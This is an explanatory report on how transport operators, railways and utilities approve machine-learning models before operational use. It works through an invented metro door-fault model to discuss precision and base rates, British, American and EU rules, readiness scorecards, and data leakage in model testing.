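# Human approval before machine-learning models enter transport and infrastructure operations: what reviews catch and what they miss

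## What an approval gate is and which models it governs

Transit agencies, railways, robotaxi companies and utilities use machine-learning models to predict equipment faults, forecast demand, advise traffic controllers and drive vehicles. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its rules from past data rather than from a programmer. To predict door motor failures, for example, engineers give an algorithm the records of many doors, some of which failed, and the algorithm finds patterns that distinguish the failed doors from the rest. Those patterns may not hold next winter or on another type of train, and a wrong prediction can strand or injure passengers. So an operator will usually want someone to approve a new model before it affects service.

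An approval gate is a point that a model may not pass on its way into operation until named people have reviewed evidence and agreed. An automatic test, however strict, is not a gate in this sense, because no named person answers for the result. A meeting without the power to stop the model is not a gate either.

### From data to operation

*Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's life into eight stages: data collection, data engineering, training, testing, release, deployment, monitoring and feedback. To illustrate these stages, suppose a metro with 300 trains wants a model that predicts each morning which trains will have a disabling door fault that day.

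Its engineers collect door-motor readings and repair records, clean the data, and turn the raw signals into usable quantities, such as how long each door took to close yesterday. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match past events as closely as possible. The engineers then test the model on records they held back from training, because a model can score well on cases it has already seen without having learned anything that applies to new ones. Cinà and colleagues describe release as a check that the model works and that its software is compatible with the computers it will run on. After deployment, the model receives live data, and staff monitor its performance and use what they learn in the next version.

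No person approves anything in that list, but other accounts include a decision. *MLOps-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on machine-learning engineering work, has a final stage with release evidence, a decision, and an earlier version to return to if something goes wrong. It ends in either "production approval or blocked release". In ordinary commercial practice, according to *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024), teams decide on deployment from the test results, often with a manager supervising and business staff taking part. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is stricter about safety-related systems, requiring independent testers to verify the model before deployment.

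The main gate therefore belongs between testing and deployment, when reviewers have evidence to examine and the model has not yet affected passengers. An agency may add other gates by releasing a model in stages, with a decision before each. It may also require approval after retraining, because a retrained model is strictly a new model and can make new mistakes.

Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi (2026) note in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* that the railway industry has no standardised certification pathway for deep learning, meaning methods built on large neural networks. Whatever the law requires for a particular system, the operator therefore has to do much of the work of judging whether a model is fit for use.

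### Approving a model and approving its outputs

Approving a model before use is a different safeguard from having a person check each of its outputs, which is what people often mean by "a human in the loop." New York's bus-lane cameras show how much the two can differ.

The cameras sit behind bus windshields, and software from Hayden AI picks out vehicles that block the lane. The city's Department of Transportation says a person reviews every violation its automated cameras record, more than 40,000 a day including those from speed and red-light cameras. Yet NBC New York, in *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*, reported that cameras on two routes had wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, more than 870 of them legally parked. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, traced the errors to how the system was set up. It lacked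 the legal parking zones that interrupt one of the bus lanes, and it issued fines on both routes during what should have been a warning period.

A reviewer who looks at one video sees one car beside one curb, but the mistake was in the map and was repeated hundreds of times. Someone approving the system for that route could have dealt with all of those tickets at once by asking whether the map included the legal parking, though it is less certain that anyone would have thought to ask. The MTA did have a safeguard before full use. Its spokesman told Rose (2025), in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers who block bus lanes*, that the 60-day warning period normally works as a "shakeout phase" for such glitches, but here the faulty set-up kept that safeguard from working. Hayden AI's chief growth officer told Rose that the trouble was "a configuration issue" and had nothing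 to do with the AI. That may well be right, and it is a good reason for a gate to cover the whole system as configured for a given street or fleet, including the model inside it.

Checking a model's outputs also doesn't reveal what the model missed, a limit that matters more for faults than for parking tickets. In the MTA's TrackInspect pilot, smartphones on subway cars record sound and vibration, a model flags suspicious spots, and track inspectors walk to each one to confirm it (MTA, 2025). These follow-up visits will expose false alarms, but finding a cracked rail that the model missed requires inspections that don't depend on its flags.

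### Four kinds of operational model

A reviewer's concerns should depend on what happens when the model is wrong, more than on the technique it uses. Image-recognition software that looks for damage on passing trains shares much of the same engineering as a driverless car's vision system, but its mistakes are maintenance errors, such as missing a damaged part.

Fault-prediction models are the most familiar kind. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso and Gama, 2022) describes the compressed-air unit on the roof of metro trains in Porto. The unit has no backup, so when it fails the train must be taken out of service immediately, and the fixed alarm thresholds used in traditional maintenance typically don't detect the failure in advance. A false alarm from a model leads to an unnecessary inspection. If the model misses a fault, the operator is roughly where it would have been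 without the model, unless it has cut its ordinary inspections because it trusts the model. Bouketta and colleagues put the cost of an unnecessary inspection at a few hundred euros and that of a safety incident after a missed brake fault at 100,000 euros or more.

Errors in demand and arrival forecasts vary in severity. Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* describes a model that has predicted train arrival and departure times for passengers since 2018, and another that forecasts crowding so that managers can send larger trains where they expect a peak. A two-minute error in an arrival time hardly matters, and a twenty-minute error means missed connections but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Deutsche Bahn also feeds its arrival forecasts into its project for AI-assisted train dispatching, where the same error could change which train goes first. A model approved for passenger information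 can therefore acquire a use that its reviewers may never have considered.

Advisory models recommend actions to the staff who control traffic. ADA-PMB, a system from Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, covers four busy regions of the German network and produces new recommendations every minute, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*. The dispatcher makes the final decision and remains responsible for the safety check. A bad recommendation has no effect unless a dispatcher accepts it, but it can then spread delay down the line. How much protection the dispatcher provides depends on having the time and information to disagree, which dispatchers may not have when the advice changes every minute. On Deutsche Bahn's suburban S-Bahn lines, a similar tool lets dispatchers preview a recommendation's effect on traffic before they decide.

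A model that advises dispatchers can also be given control later. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Capacity and Traffic Management System* sets out a plan for an AI-based system to control traffic on the main S-Bahn line through Stuttgart from 2029. Good results in an advisory role would be useful evidence for giving a model control, but some of those results would be due to dispatchers rejecting its bad advice.

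Perception and driving models interpret data from cameras or other sensors, and in a driverless vehicle their output becomes steering or braking within a fraction of a second. If the model misses a pedestrian, someone may die, and if it detects an obstacle that isn't there, the vehicle may brake hard in traffic. No person can approve each output at that speed, so human approval has to come before the model is put into use. The robotaxi company Waymo has already made nearly 30 million driverless trips, according to APTA vice president Art Guzzetti in the Eno Center for Transportation's *AI and AV are the New Drivers of the Ever-Evolving Public Transit Future*. New York's bus cameras also use perception models, but the worst result of an error there is a fine for the wrong driver.

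The American Public Transportation Association (APTA) surveyed 32 of its member agencies about where they use such tools. APTA (2026) divided transit work into eight areas, from fares to maintenance, and found AI most often in customer support and customer analytics. When plans are counted along with current use, back-office work comes first, at 50% of agencies, and operations second, at 47%. These percentages include agencies that only intend to get a system, so they don't show how many already run AI in their operations. With 32 respondents, each agency moves the result by about three percentage points. Still, the gap between present use and plans suggests that many agencies have yet to make their first decision about an operational model.

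Reviewers may need to reconcile the evidence they receive. APTA credits a fault-prediction system for New York's buses with a 75% rise in maintenance productivity. Guzzetti adds that this was in a test fleet. Cohen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Transit Asset Management*, gives 43% for the MTA's system, alongside the same 24% cut in material costs that APTA reports. The two productivity figures may both be correct for different periods or groups of buses, but an agency deciding whether to buy the product would need to know what each one covers.

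### Recall, precision and the base rate

Three quantities describe how well a fault predictor works. The first is the base rate, which is how often the event happens, whatever the model predicts. Suppose that in the invented metro, a disabling door fault occurs on 1 in 500 train-days (a train-day is one train on one day). With 300 trains running every day, the metro has 109,500 train-days and about 219 faults a year.

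Recall is the share of real faults that the model flags. At 80% recall, the invented model catches about 175 of the 219 faults and misses 44. If it also raises an alarm on only 1% of the 109,281 train-days without a fault, it produces about 1,093 false alarms.

| Invented metro, one year | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-days with a door fault | 175 | 44 | 219 |
| Train-days without a fault | 1,093 | 108,188 | 109,281 |
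| Total | 1,268 | 108,232 | 109,500 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 175 out of 1,268, or about 14%. Six alarms in seven send a technician to a healthy door. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)),

and the base rate pulls hard on the result. Put the same model on a fleet where doors fail on 1 train-day in 50 and precision rises to about 62%. If they fail on 1 in 5,000, it drops below 2%. The recall and false-alarm rate have not changed at all, so a supplier can quote both honestly from another customer's older trains and still leave the metro with a very wrong idea of what its technicians will experience.

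Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is misleading here. The invented model is right on about 99.0% of train-days, but a model that never raises an alarm would be right on 99.8%. Bouketta and colleagues warn against relying on accuracy because fault rates in railway operation are typically below 1%. Yet it is the most commonly reported measure in the 68 railway studies they surveyed, appearing in 42, while only 38 report precision or recall.

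A single good number can mislead in the same way. A Google executive said in the MTA's announcement that TrackInspect had identified 92% of the defect locations that track inspectors found. This is high recall, but the announcement doesn't give the model's precision, and a model that flagged every yard of track would have 100% recall. The 92% also covers only defects the inspectors found, so missing a defect they overlooked doesn't count against the model.

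Most such models score each case, and engineers choose the score that triggers an alarm. Reviewers approve this alarm level along with the model, because lowering it would let the metro catch more of the 44 missed faults but cause more false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse.

### What a gate can do

Reviewers who are not ready to approve a model can refuse it, limit it, delay it, or attach conditions. The right choice depends on the use as much as on the model. If the invented metro plans to withdraw every train that triggers an alarm, it will pull about three healthy trains a day from service to prevent a door fault roughly every other day, and reviewers might well refuse the model. If an alarm only sends a technician to inspect the doors for ten minutes overnight, a year's alarms take about 211 hours of work. At that workload, 14% precision looks worthwhile, so reviewers could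 limit the model to overnight inspections and not let its alarms change the timetable.

They could also delay the decision, for example because the test records cover only the summer and doors behave differently in the cold. Or they could approve the model with conditions. Cohen advises agencies to begin with part of the fleet, record the breakdown rate and maintenance costs beforehand, and set "a clear decision gate" for whether and how to expand. He also wants contracts to give the agency approval rights over model updates, so that a supplier cannot replace the version reviewers examined. For the invented metro, another obvious condition is to continue ordinary door inspections at their present interval, because the model will still miss 44 faults a year.

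## Deciding how strict the approval must be

The invented metro could use its door-fault model to add door inspections or to cancel existing ones. The model and its test scores would be the same in both cases, but a review that is good enough for adding inspections might not be nearly thorough enough for cancelling them. The operator therefore has to work out how much harm the proposed use could do, and whether the law requires a specific person or body to approve it, before anyone looks at evidence.

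Britain's mainline railway has a written method for judging the harm. It covers all kinds of changes, from new signalling to a reorganised maintenance department, and is also mandatory for any machine-learning model that could affect safety.

### Britain's significance test

The Common Safety Method for risk evaluation and assessment is a European regulation from 2013 that Britain kept, with amendments, after leaving the EU. The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), the safety regulator's guide to the method, starts with whoever wants to make the change, usually a train operator or the manager of the tracks and signals. This "proposer" first decides whether the change could affect safety at all. If it couldn't, the proposer records the reasons and goes no further. If it could, the proposer uses six criteria to decide whether the change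 is "significant":

- **Consequence of failure:** the worst credible result if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside the system.
- **Novelty:** whether the change is new to the railway industry, or just new to this organisation.
- **Complexity:** how complicated the change is.
- **Monitoring:** whether the proposer can watch the change throughout its life and step in when needed.
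- **Reversibility:** whether the proposer can go back to the earlier system.
- **Additionality:** whether earlier safety-related changes, none of them significant alone, become significant when combined with this one.

The regulation does not weight or rank these criteria or set thresholds for them, so two competent engineers could reach different answers. The Office of Rail and Road suggests a sequence that makes the judgement more orderly.

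Additionality comes first because it determines what the proposer is judging. The proposer considers the new change together with any relevant changes made since the organisation last applied the full method, or since 23 May 2013 if it never has. Splitting a large change into smaller ones to stay below the threshold is against the rules.

Next, the proposer uses novelty and complexity together to judge how uncertain the outcome is, and weighs that uncertainty against the consequence of failure. The regulator writes this as a multiplication but doesn't expect anyone to put numbers in. A change is significant when the uncertainty is high and the consequence is severe, but not when both are low.

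In the cases in between, the decision depends on monitoring and reversibility. For monitoring, the regulator asks, "Can I see what is going on and react in time?" To answer yes, the proposer needs both sensors and a procedure for staff to act on the warnings. Reversibility means that the proposer can prevent or limit harm in time, whether by restoring the old system or in some other way. If the proposer can't monitor the change adequately or can't undo its effects, the change is probably significant.

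An obvious weakness of the method is that the proposer makes this decision. An independent assessor later examines the risk work on a significant change, but has no power to question whether the proposer classified a change correctly. The regulator may inspect the reasoning, and mainline operators must summarise their significance decisions in an annual safety report, but these checks can come long after a model has entered service. A project team under pressure to deploy therefore has some freedom to choose its own level of scrutiny, and an operator would be wise to give the decision to someone outside the team.

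### The door-fault model judged twice

Suppose the invented metro is in Britain. The Common Safety Method wouldn't strictly bind it, because metros on the regulator's approved list are exempt. The metro would still come under the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 (ROGS). According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Our Health and Safety policy, strategy and statutory work*, these require metros such as London Underground to maintain a safety management system and hold a safety certificate or authorisation that the regulator has approved. A metro may also choose to use the method, and the invented one does.

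Under the first proposal, an alarm sends a technician to inspect the train's doors overnight, and all ordinary inspections continue. Under the second, a train gets its monthly door inspection only if the model has raised an alarm that month.

| Criterion | An alarm adds an inspection | No alarm cancels an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | Wasted technician time | A defective door stays in service and could trap a passenger |
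| Novelty | New to this metro | New to this metro, with no records of doors left uninspected |
| Complexity | One data feed and one extra depot task | Also changes inspection rules and depot staffing |
| Monitoring | Technicians check every alarm, and ordinary inspections expose some misses | Misses come to light mainly when doors fail in service |
| Reversibility | Staff ignore the alarms | Ending the policy leaves a backlog of unchecked doors |
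| Additionality | No earlier changes | The earlier approval counts as part of the change |
| Verdict | Not significant | Significant |

How strict the approval must be depends mostly on the consequence of failure. When the model only adds inspections, the metro can rely on the monthly inspection as a safety barrier outside the system if the model misses something, but the second proposal removes that barrier.

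The only faults in the model's training records are *disabling* ones, which put a train out of service. Suppose the monthly inspection also covers the rubber edge that makes a door reopen when it closes on someone's hand. A door with a worn edge may still open and close normally, so the fault doesn't disable the train and doesn't appear in the records. Even 100% recall for disabling faults would not show that the metro could safely stop inspecting the edges.

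The second change would eliminate well over half of the inspections. Monthly inspections of 300 trains come to 3,600 a year, while the model raises 1,268 alarms a year, each leading to at most one inspection.

Operators want to make changes like this. In September 2026 Britain's transport department published a strategy for Great British Railways, the new public body for the railway. Mondaq's *GBR Rolling Stock & Infrastructure Strategy* lists among the strategy's aims a shift from maintenance at fixed intervals to maintenance based on condition and prediction. Such a shift can be sensible, because inspecting healthy equipment costs money and sometimes introduces faults. But an operator that has used a model for advice for a year may see cancelling inspections as a small next step, although under this test it is a different and much larger change.

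### What a "significant" verdict requires

Even when a change is not significant, ordinary safety law requires the proposer to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. The Office of Rail and Road strongly recommends using the full method anyway, though the proposer may leave out the independent assessor.

The proposer must use the full method for a significant change. The proposer first defines the system, including its purpose, boundaries, the people who work with it and how it behaves after a failure. The definition also lists the assumptions behind the assessment, because these set the limits within which the operator may use the system. The proposer then identifies the hazards and shows in one or more of three ways that each is under control.

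The proposer can follow a code of practice that the railway industry widely accepts. That will be difficult for a deep-learning model because railways have no standard way to certify one. The proposer can also compare the system with a similar one that is already acceptably safe in service. Another metro's good experience with the same door model would help, but only if its trains, working conditions and connections to other systems were similar. The regulator says service history alone is unlikely to prove the safety of a technical system that must fail very rarely.

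The remaining way is to estimate the risk explicitly. Suppose the metro's monthly inspections now catch 300 developing faults a year before they can disable a door. If the model flagged 80% of these, as it does in its test, it would catch 240 and miss 60. Added to the 44 disabling faults it already misses, these would bring the number that nobody catches in advance to as many as 104 a year, more than twice the present number.

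Even this figure depends on an assumption that the metro cannot check. The model had 80% recall on faults that occurred *despite* monthly inspections. Technicians repaired the other 300 early, so the records don't show what the motor readings would have looked like if those faults had been left to grow. Recall might turn out higher or lower than 80%. The method would require the metro to record the assumption and review it once the system was in use. The metro could get better evidence beforehand by running the model for several months while continuing every inspection.

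At the end, the proposer signs a declaration that all identified hazards are under control. An independent assessor reports on the risk work, but the proposer remains responsible for the change.

An operator that buys its model from a supplier still has the duty. Under the method, the manufacturer's change is complete when the product goes on the market. A railway that wants to use the product on a particular route or fleet then becomes the proposer of a new change. It need not repeat the manufacturer's assessment, but it must examine whether the product fits safely into its own operation. The New York bus-lane cameras went wrong at this stage, when a general product was used on a street with its own parking rules.

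### Turning the criteria into questions about AI

The six criteria are general, and an engineer who knows train doors well may not know what makes a model complex or hard to monitor. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body, has built an AI Change Toolkit to help. According to RSSB's *Enabling the effective introduction of AI solutions into rail*, the toolkit begins with open questions that help users define the change they want to make. Further questions, based on the significance criteria, identify concerns about that change, and the toolkit then directs users to guidance on each concern.

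The opening questions may be the most useful part because they require a team to describe what will change, so it would have to mention the inspections. If the team described its project only as "a model that predicts door faults", it could reach either verdict in the table above.

The toolkit is still a proof of concept, and RSSB is refining the two sets of questions and filling in the guidance. RSSB reports very positive feedback from the industry, which is an encouraging sign that the toolkit is usable. A better test would be to give several teams the same proposal and see whether using the toolkit brought their verdicts closer together.

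### Britain's decision to use existing rules

In January 2026, three British government ministers asked the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, to explain how it would enable safe innovation with AI. Its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026*, published on 29 May 2026, says the regulator will apply existing safety law to the activities in which railways use AI and will not regulate the technology itself. The plan proposes no special approval for AI. Paul Appleton, the regulator's deputy director for railway safety, similarly says that operators should oversee software risks in general in the same way as any other safety risk.

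There is a good case for using a railway's general safety procedure to approve models. The railway already knows how to run its safety management system, and a hazard to passengers matters equally whether it comes from a model or a worn bearing. A separate AI procedure could also miss wider changes that accompany the model, such as cancelled inspections. But a general procedure works only if the people using it know which questions to ask about a model, and a review of ROGS found low awareness of existing standards and guidance.

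The plan is meant to close that gap with new guidance. The Office of Rail and Road's *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail and road* (2026) gives the end of September as the first deadline, for a Digital Safety Strategy and a chapter on the risks of digital systems. No announcement of either had been found by 7 October 2026. Updated guidance on how ROGS and the Common Safety Method apply to AI is due between October and December 2026. Until it appears, proposers have the general guide from December 2024.

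The regulator also intends to report by the end of March 2027 on the use of AI in authorising new trains and infrastructure, and on whether regulatory "sandboxes" would help. In a sandbox, a company tries something new for a limited time under the regulator's supervision.

### American rules for federal bodies and for transit agencies

Most federal AI policy in the United States applies only to the federal government's own use of AI, not to transit. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards.

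An order from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) applies this approach to the department's own staff. The chief data and artificial intelligence officer reviews and approves new and high-impact uses of AI, together with privacy, legal and security officials and the part of the department that wants the system. The Federal Aviation Administration has separate approval powers. Parts of the department that already use AI have up to six months to list it, and they may ask for a waiver for a compelling business reason. The order's effective date is unclear because its header is dated 26 August 2026, but the line for the effective date still contains the placeholder "July XX."

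The policy expressly excludes AI used or developed by regulated companies or recipients of the department's funds. A city metro that buys trains with federal money therefore doesn't need the department's AI officer to approve its door-fault model.

The department's definition of high-impact AI is still worth borrowing. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, health and safety or critical infrastructure. An alarm that adds an inspection is only one of several reasons to look at a door, but the model's output is the principal basis for the decision when an inspection is cancelled because the model raised no alarm. The British and American tests are worded very differently, but both draw the line between these two uses of the door model.

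General safety law does bind transit agencies. Part 673 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires most agencies that receive federal transit funding to have a safety plan and a safety management system. Rail systems and larger bus operators must also have a process for identifying changes that could introduce hazards or affect safety performance, and must assess the risk of any such change before making it. Small bus operators are exempt from this part of the rule.

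Rail transit also has state safety oversight, under Part 674. A state agency reviews and approves each rail system's safety plan, checks that the operator follows it and can investigate accidents. The federal rules do not generally require the agency to approve each new model. If the invented metro were in the United States, it would probably decide on its door model itself, through a process the agency could inspect.

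American agencies have little shared guidance on how to do this. The Transportation Research Board's *Measuring and Mitigating Risk in Transit Automation Testing and Implementation* describes a $75,000 study (May 2026 to April 2027) of how agencies handle the safety risks of automation and AI. According to the project description, agencies differ widely on basic matters such as false alarms, missed events and testing, and no research yet gives them a comprehensive guide from procurement to daily management.

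### Central approval and readiness scorecards

State governments sometimes add their own approval. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs* (Egge, Tate and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation in the 50 states and Washington, D.C., as of November 2025. DOTs are departments of transportation, which mainly run highways.

| Statewide AI policy, November 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
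| No statewide policy | 17 |
| Guidance that is not binding | 3 |
| Binding policy, no prior approval | 22 |
| Binding policy, approval or review required | 9 |

The nine are Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Ohio, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Virginia. Virginia has the longest process, with four levels of approval. Its transport department must register a system and get approval from its own technology representative and its information security officer. The state's technology agency and chief information officer then review the use. Finally, the cabinet secretary responsible for the department decides, in consultation with the governor's chief counsel. Indiana requires approval for all AI use, a readiness assessment, and a new evaluation every year.

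How much of this applies to an operational model depends on what each policy covers. Tennessee's policy covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, so a door-fault predictor would fall outside it. Ohio's council also approves generative AI. Georgia defines AI broadly enough to include quite simple machine-learning models, and its agencies need approval before procuring any AI tool. If a city's transit authority is legally separate from the state government, it would also have to check whether the policy applies to it.

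Some states without central approval still regulate how AI outputs are used. Arkansas requires public bodies to adopt AI policies under which a human makes the final decision, and Florida's transport department requires staff to review what AI produces.

Egge and colleagues object that central vetting can inhibit small or exploratory projects. This is plausible because four levels of approval take about as much work for a three-month trial on ten trains as for a permanent system on 300, and the trial has much less benefit to justify that work. A department that skips the trial may never collect the local evidence needed for a good approval decision. Egge and colleagues base their view on state policies and interviews with practitioners, which are better evidence that the obstacle exists than of how many trials it has stopped.

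Even a small trial can injure someone, so it makes sense to keep approval but let the effort depend on what the trial can affect. If the invented metro only records the model's predictions and nobody acts on them, a manager and a data specialist could reasonably approve the trial in an afternoon. If the trial ends door inspections on the same ten trains, it should not get a lighter review just because it is a trial. San José in California already does something similar for generative AI, where staff have less freedom when the risk of a data leak or other harm is higher. North Carolina lets individual agencies decide, provided they assess and reduce the risks, and some agencies are setting up committees to help.

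Central approval can also come too early. State agencies buy most of their AI from suppliers, and several of these policies tie approval to the purchase. At that point the supplier may not have configured the model for local roads or trains, or tested it there. Approval to buy a product therefore can't replace approval to use it in operations.

A readiness scorecard can help an agency sort proposals. The Federal Highway Administration's *AI Governance in Transportation* suggests that a steering committee drawn from across the agency review each project, possibly using a checklist covering data quality, safety, ethical implications and expected value. Agencies with few staff can appoint one person to judge readiness and safety, and discuss AI in meetings they already hold. These are suggestions, not requirements. California's transport department is developing its own readiness assessment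 and a method for ranking proposed uses.

A scorecard becomes risky when an agency adds up the points. Suppose the invented metro scores each heading out of five. Using the model to add inspections gets 3 for data, 5 for safety, 5 for ethics and 2 for value, because it saves little money. Using it to cancel inspections gets 3, 2, 5 and 5, in the same order. Both total 15 because the larger saving makes up for the poorer safety. The metro can prevent this by requiring a minimum safety score, or by using the scorecard only to rank projects that have already passed a safety test.

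### Software changes on electricity networks

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for electric utilities, and federal regulators can enforce them in the United States. One of its cybersecurity standards, CIP-010, covers changes to computer systems. For covered systems that could have a medium or high impact on the grid, a utility must authorise software changes, identify the security controls they might affect, and verify afterwards that those controls still work. For high-impact systems, such as those in a large control centre, it must also test changes beforehand where technically feasible.

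CIP-010 does require approval for changes, but that approval is meant to protect security and doesn't cover the accuracy of a model's forecasts. A utility could install a new demand-forecasting model with every security control intact and satisfy the standard even though the model badly underestimates demand on very hot days.

Many models will also fall outside the standard, which covers systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that recommends which transformers to inspect next month would normally be too remote from live operation to qualify, and most local distribution networks are not part of the bulk power system that NERC's standards protect. A utility therefore needs its own test of a model's accuracy and consequences. The Common Safety Method's six criteria would serve reasonably well, although they come from railways.

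### Which uses are high-risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union has a law specifically about AI, the AI Act of 2024, which places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. It applies to transport and utilities in two ways.

One route is the list of uses in the Act's third annex, which includes AI used as a safety component in managing or operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that keeps the pressure in a gas network within safe limits could qualify. A forecast that helps an electricity company plan its purchases usually would not, because its purpose is commercial. Developers can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but they must document the argument.

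The other route covers AI that is a safety component of a product already subject to EU safety law and to an outside check. This includes AI in mainline railways and road vehicles, but the Act's main requirements do not apply directly to these products. The EU has to take those requirements into account when it writes future rules under its railway and vehicle laws, so a railway will meet them mostly through its existing approval process.

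Neither route appears to cover metros. The annex mentions road traffic but not rail, and the EU law on mainline railways excludes metros. The invented metro's door-fault model may therefore not count as high-risk, even if the metro uses it to cancel inspections. An operator that sorted its models by the Act alone would then put this one in the wrong group.

For the uses on the annex's infrastructure list, the developer can assess its own compliance without outside certification. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation using the system must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs. If that organisation changes the system's intended purpose so that the new use is high-risk, it takes on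 the developer's duties. For example, a utility that turned an advisory model into an automatic safety control could take on those duties.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, which include road traffic and utilities, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

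## The evidence reviewers need about the model

Once an operator knows how much harm a proposed use could do, its reviewers need evidence about the model itself. Before they decide, the project team gives them a set of documents called the evidence file. Suppose the invented metro makes the more modest of its two proposals, which uses the door-fault model only to add inspections. Even if every statement in the file is true, the reviewers could still approve a model that doesn't work.

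### Intended use and limits

The file should begin by stating the model's purpose precisely enough that staff can later tell when the metro has used the model beyond it. "Predicts door faults" is too vague. A better statement for the invented metro would be: "By 1 a.m. each day, the model lists the trains likely to have a disabling door fault in the coming day's service, so that technicians can inspect them before the first departure at 5 a.m." The statement would also include the model's limits: it covers the two types of train now in the fleet, it doesn't cover the doors' rubber edges, and its output is not a reason to skip an inspection.

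The time of day of the test readings matters. If the team tested the model on readings that included the morning's first trips, the model could score very well, because a door that fails at nine may already be closing slowly at six. But by six the train has left the depot, so the warning would come too late for an inspection.

A stated limit can also falsely reassure reviewers. If the file limits the model to temperatures above −10°C, reviewers should ask who or what will stop the metro from using the model's output in colder weather.

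### Where the data and labels came from

A label is the answer attached to each record, here "fault" or "no fault". The invented metro takes its labels from repair records, so they depend on what depot staff write down. If one depot fixes door faults without recording them, the model will learn to predict "no fault" for that depot's trains. A test that uses the same records will count those wrong predictions as correct.

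Some labels come from a formula. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) uses public data from a bearing that ran until it failed. Nobody had recorded when the damage began, so the paper puts the first 55% of the run in the healthiest class, the next 25% in a middle class and the last 20% in the worst. The paper is open about this, but a 90% score against such labels would show that a model can tell early readings from late ones, which isn't quite the same as detecting damage.

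A model's inputs can also be estimates, so reviewers need to know which columns were measured by a sensor and which were calculated. *Low-Data Predictive Maintenance of Railway Station Doors and Elevators* (2026), for example, converts uncertain passenger flows into a measure of how heavily people use each door, which is sensible when data are scarce.

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a test includes information that the model would not have in real use, which inflates its score. This could happen with the door-fault model in two different ways.

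Suppose a door motor on train 117 draws an unusual current, and the train has disabling faults on 3, 5 and 9 March before technicians find the cause. The engineers randomly assign each train-day to the training or test data. If 3 and 9 March go into the training data and 5 March goes into the test data, the model can get 5 March right by recognising train 117's unusual motor current, without having learned any sign of failure that would apply to another train.

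Repair codes cause a worse leak. On the evening of 5 March a technician replaces the motor and enters a repair code, which the database files under that date. If the daily record includes the code, the model only has to learn that a repair code means a fault. It will score close to 100% in the test and be useless at 1 a.m., before anyone has entered a code. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a medical version of this mistake, in which models predicted sepsis partly from the antibiotics doctors had given to treat it.

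The remedy for the first problem is to split the data by date and by train. With three years of records, the invented metro could do it like this:

| | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 225 trains | Training | Extra test on familiar trains |
| The other 75 trains | Not used | Main test on unfamiliar trains |

In the main test, both the trains and the dates are new to the model. The extra test is closer to everyday use because the metro will mostly run the model on trains from its training data. If the model does much better on those trains than on new ones, it is probably recognising individual trains, and its results may get worse as technicians replace motors or new trains arrive.

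This split doesn't remove the leak from the repair codes, which would also be in the 2025 records. To remove it, the metro has to rebuild each record as it stood at 1 a.m., which is possible only if the database stores when staff made each entry as well as the date the entry refers to.

Other leaks are less obvious. Engineers may scale the readings with averages calculated from all the data, including the test data. Or they may try twenty models on the test set and report the best. Vieira and colleagues warn against both. The usual way to prevent the second is to choose the model and its alarm level on a separate validation set and save the test set for one final measurement.

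### How much difference leakage makes

Most of the evidence comes from bearings, the parts that let wheels and shafts turn. Vieira and colleagues report that in earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% when models were tested on different bearings from those used in training. They note that these comparisons are flawed because holding back some bearings for the test also left fewer for training, which could lower accuracy by itself.

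One simulation tested the same trained models on bearings from the training data, which is a leaky test, and on new bearings. It had 48 simulated bearings, each with its own strong signature, and three weaker signals of real damage. The best possible detector would be right 90.3% of the time. On bearings from the training data, the models beat that limit, which shows that they were relying on the signatures. The leaky test also ranked the models wrongly. It favored logistic regression over a small decision tree, but the tree was better on new bearings whenever training had included at least four bearings. A team using a leaky test could therefore give reviewers the worse model.

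The mistake is common. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 and found that 17 had split their data in ways that could put the same bearing in both the training and test sets. Eight of these had split it at random and nine by operating conditions such as load. The remaining paper didn't explain its split. All but one of the 18 reported results above 97%. The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were selected at random, but reviewers who see a score of 99% would do well to ask first how the data was split.

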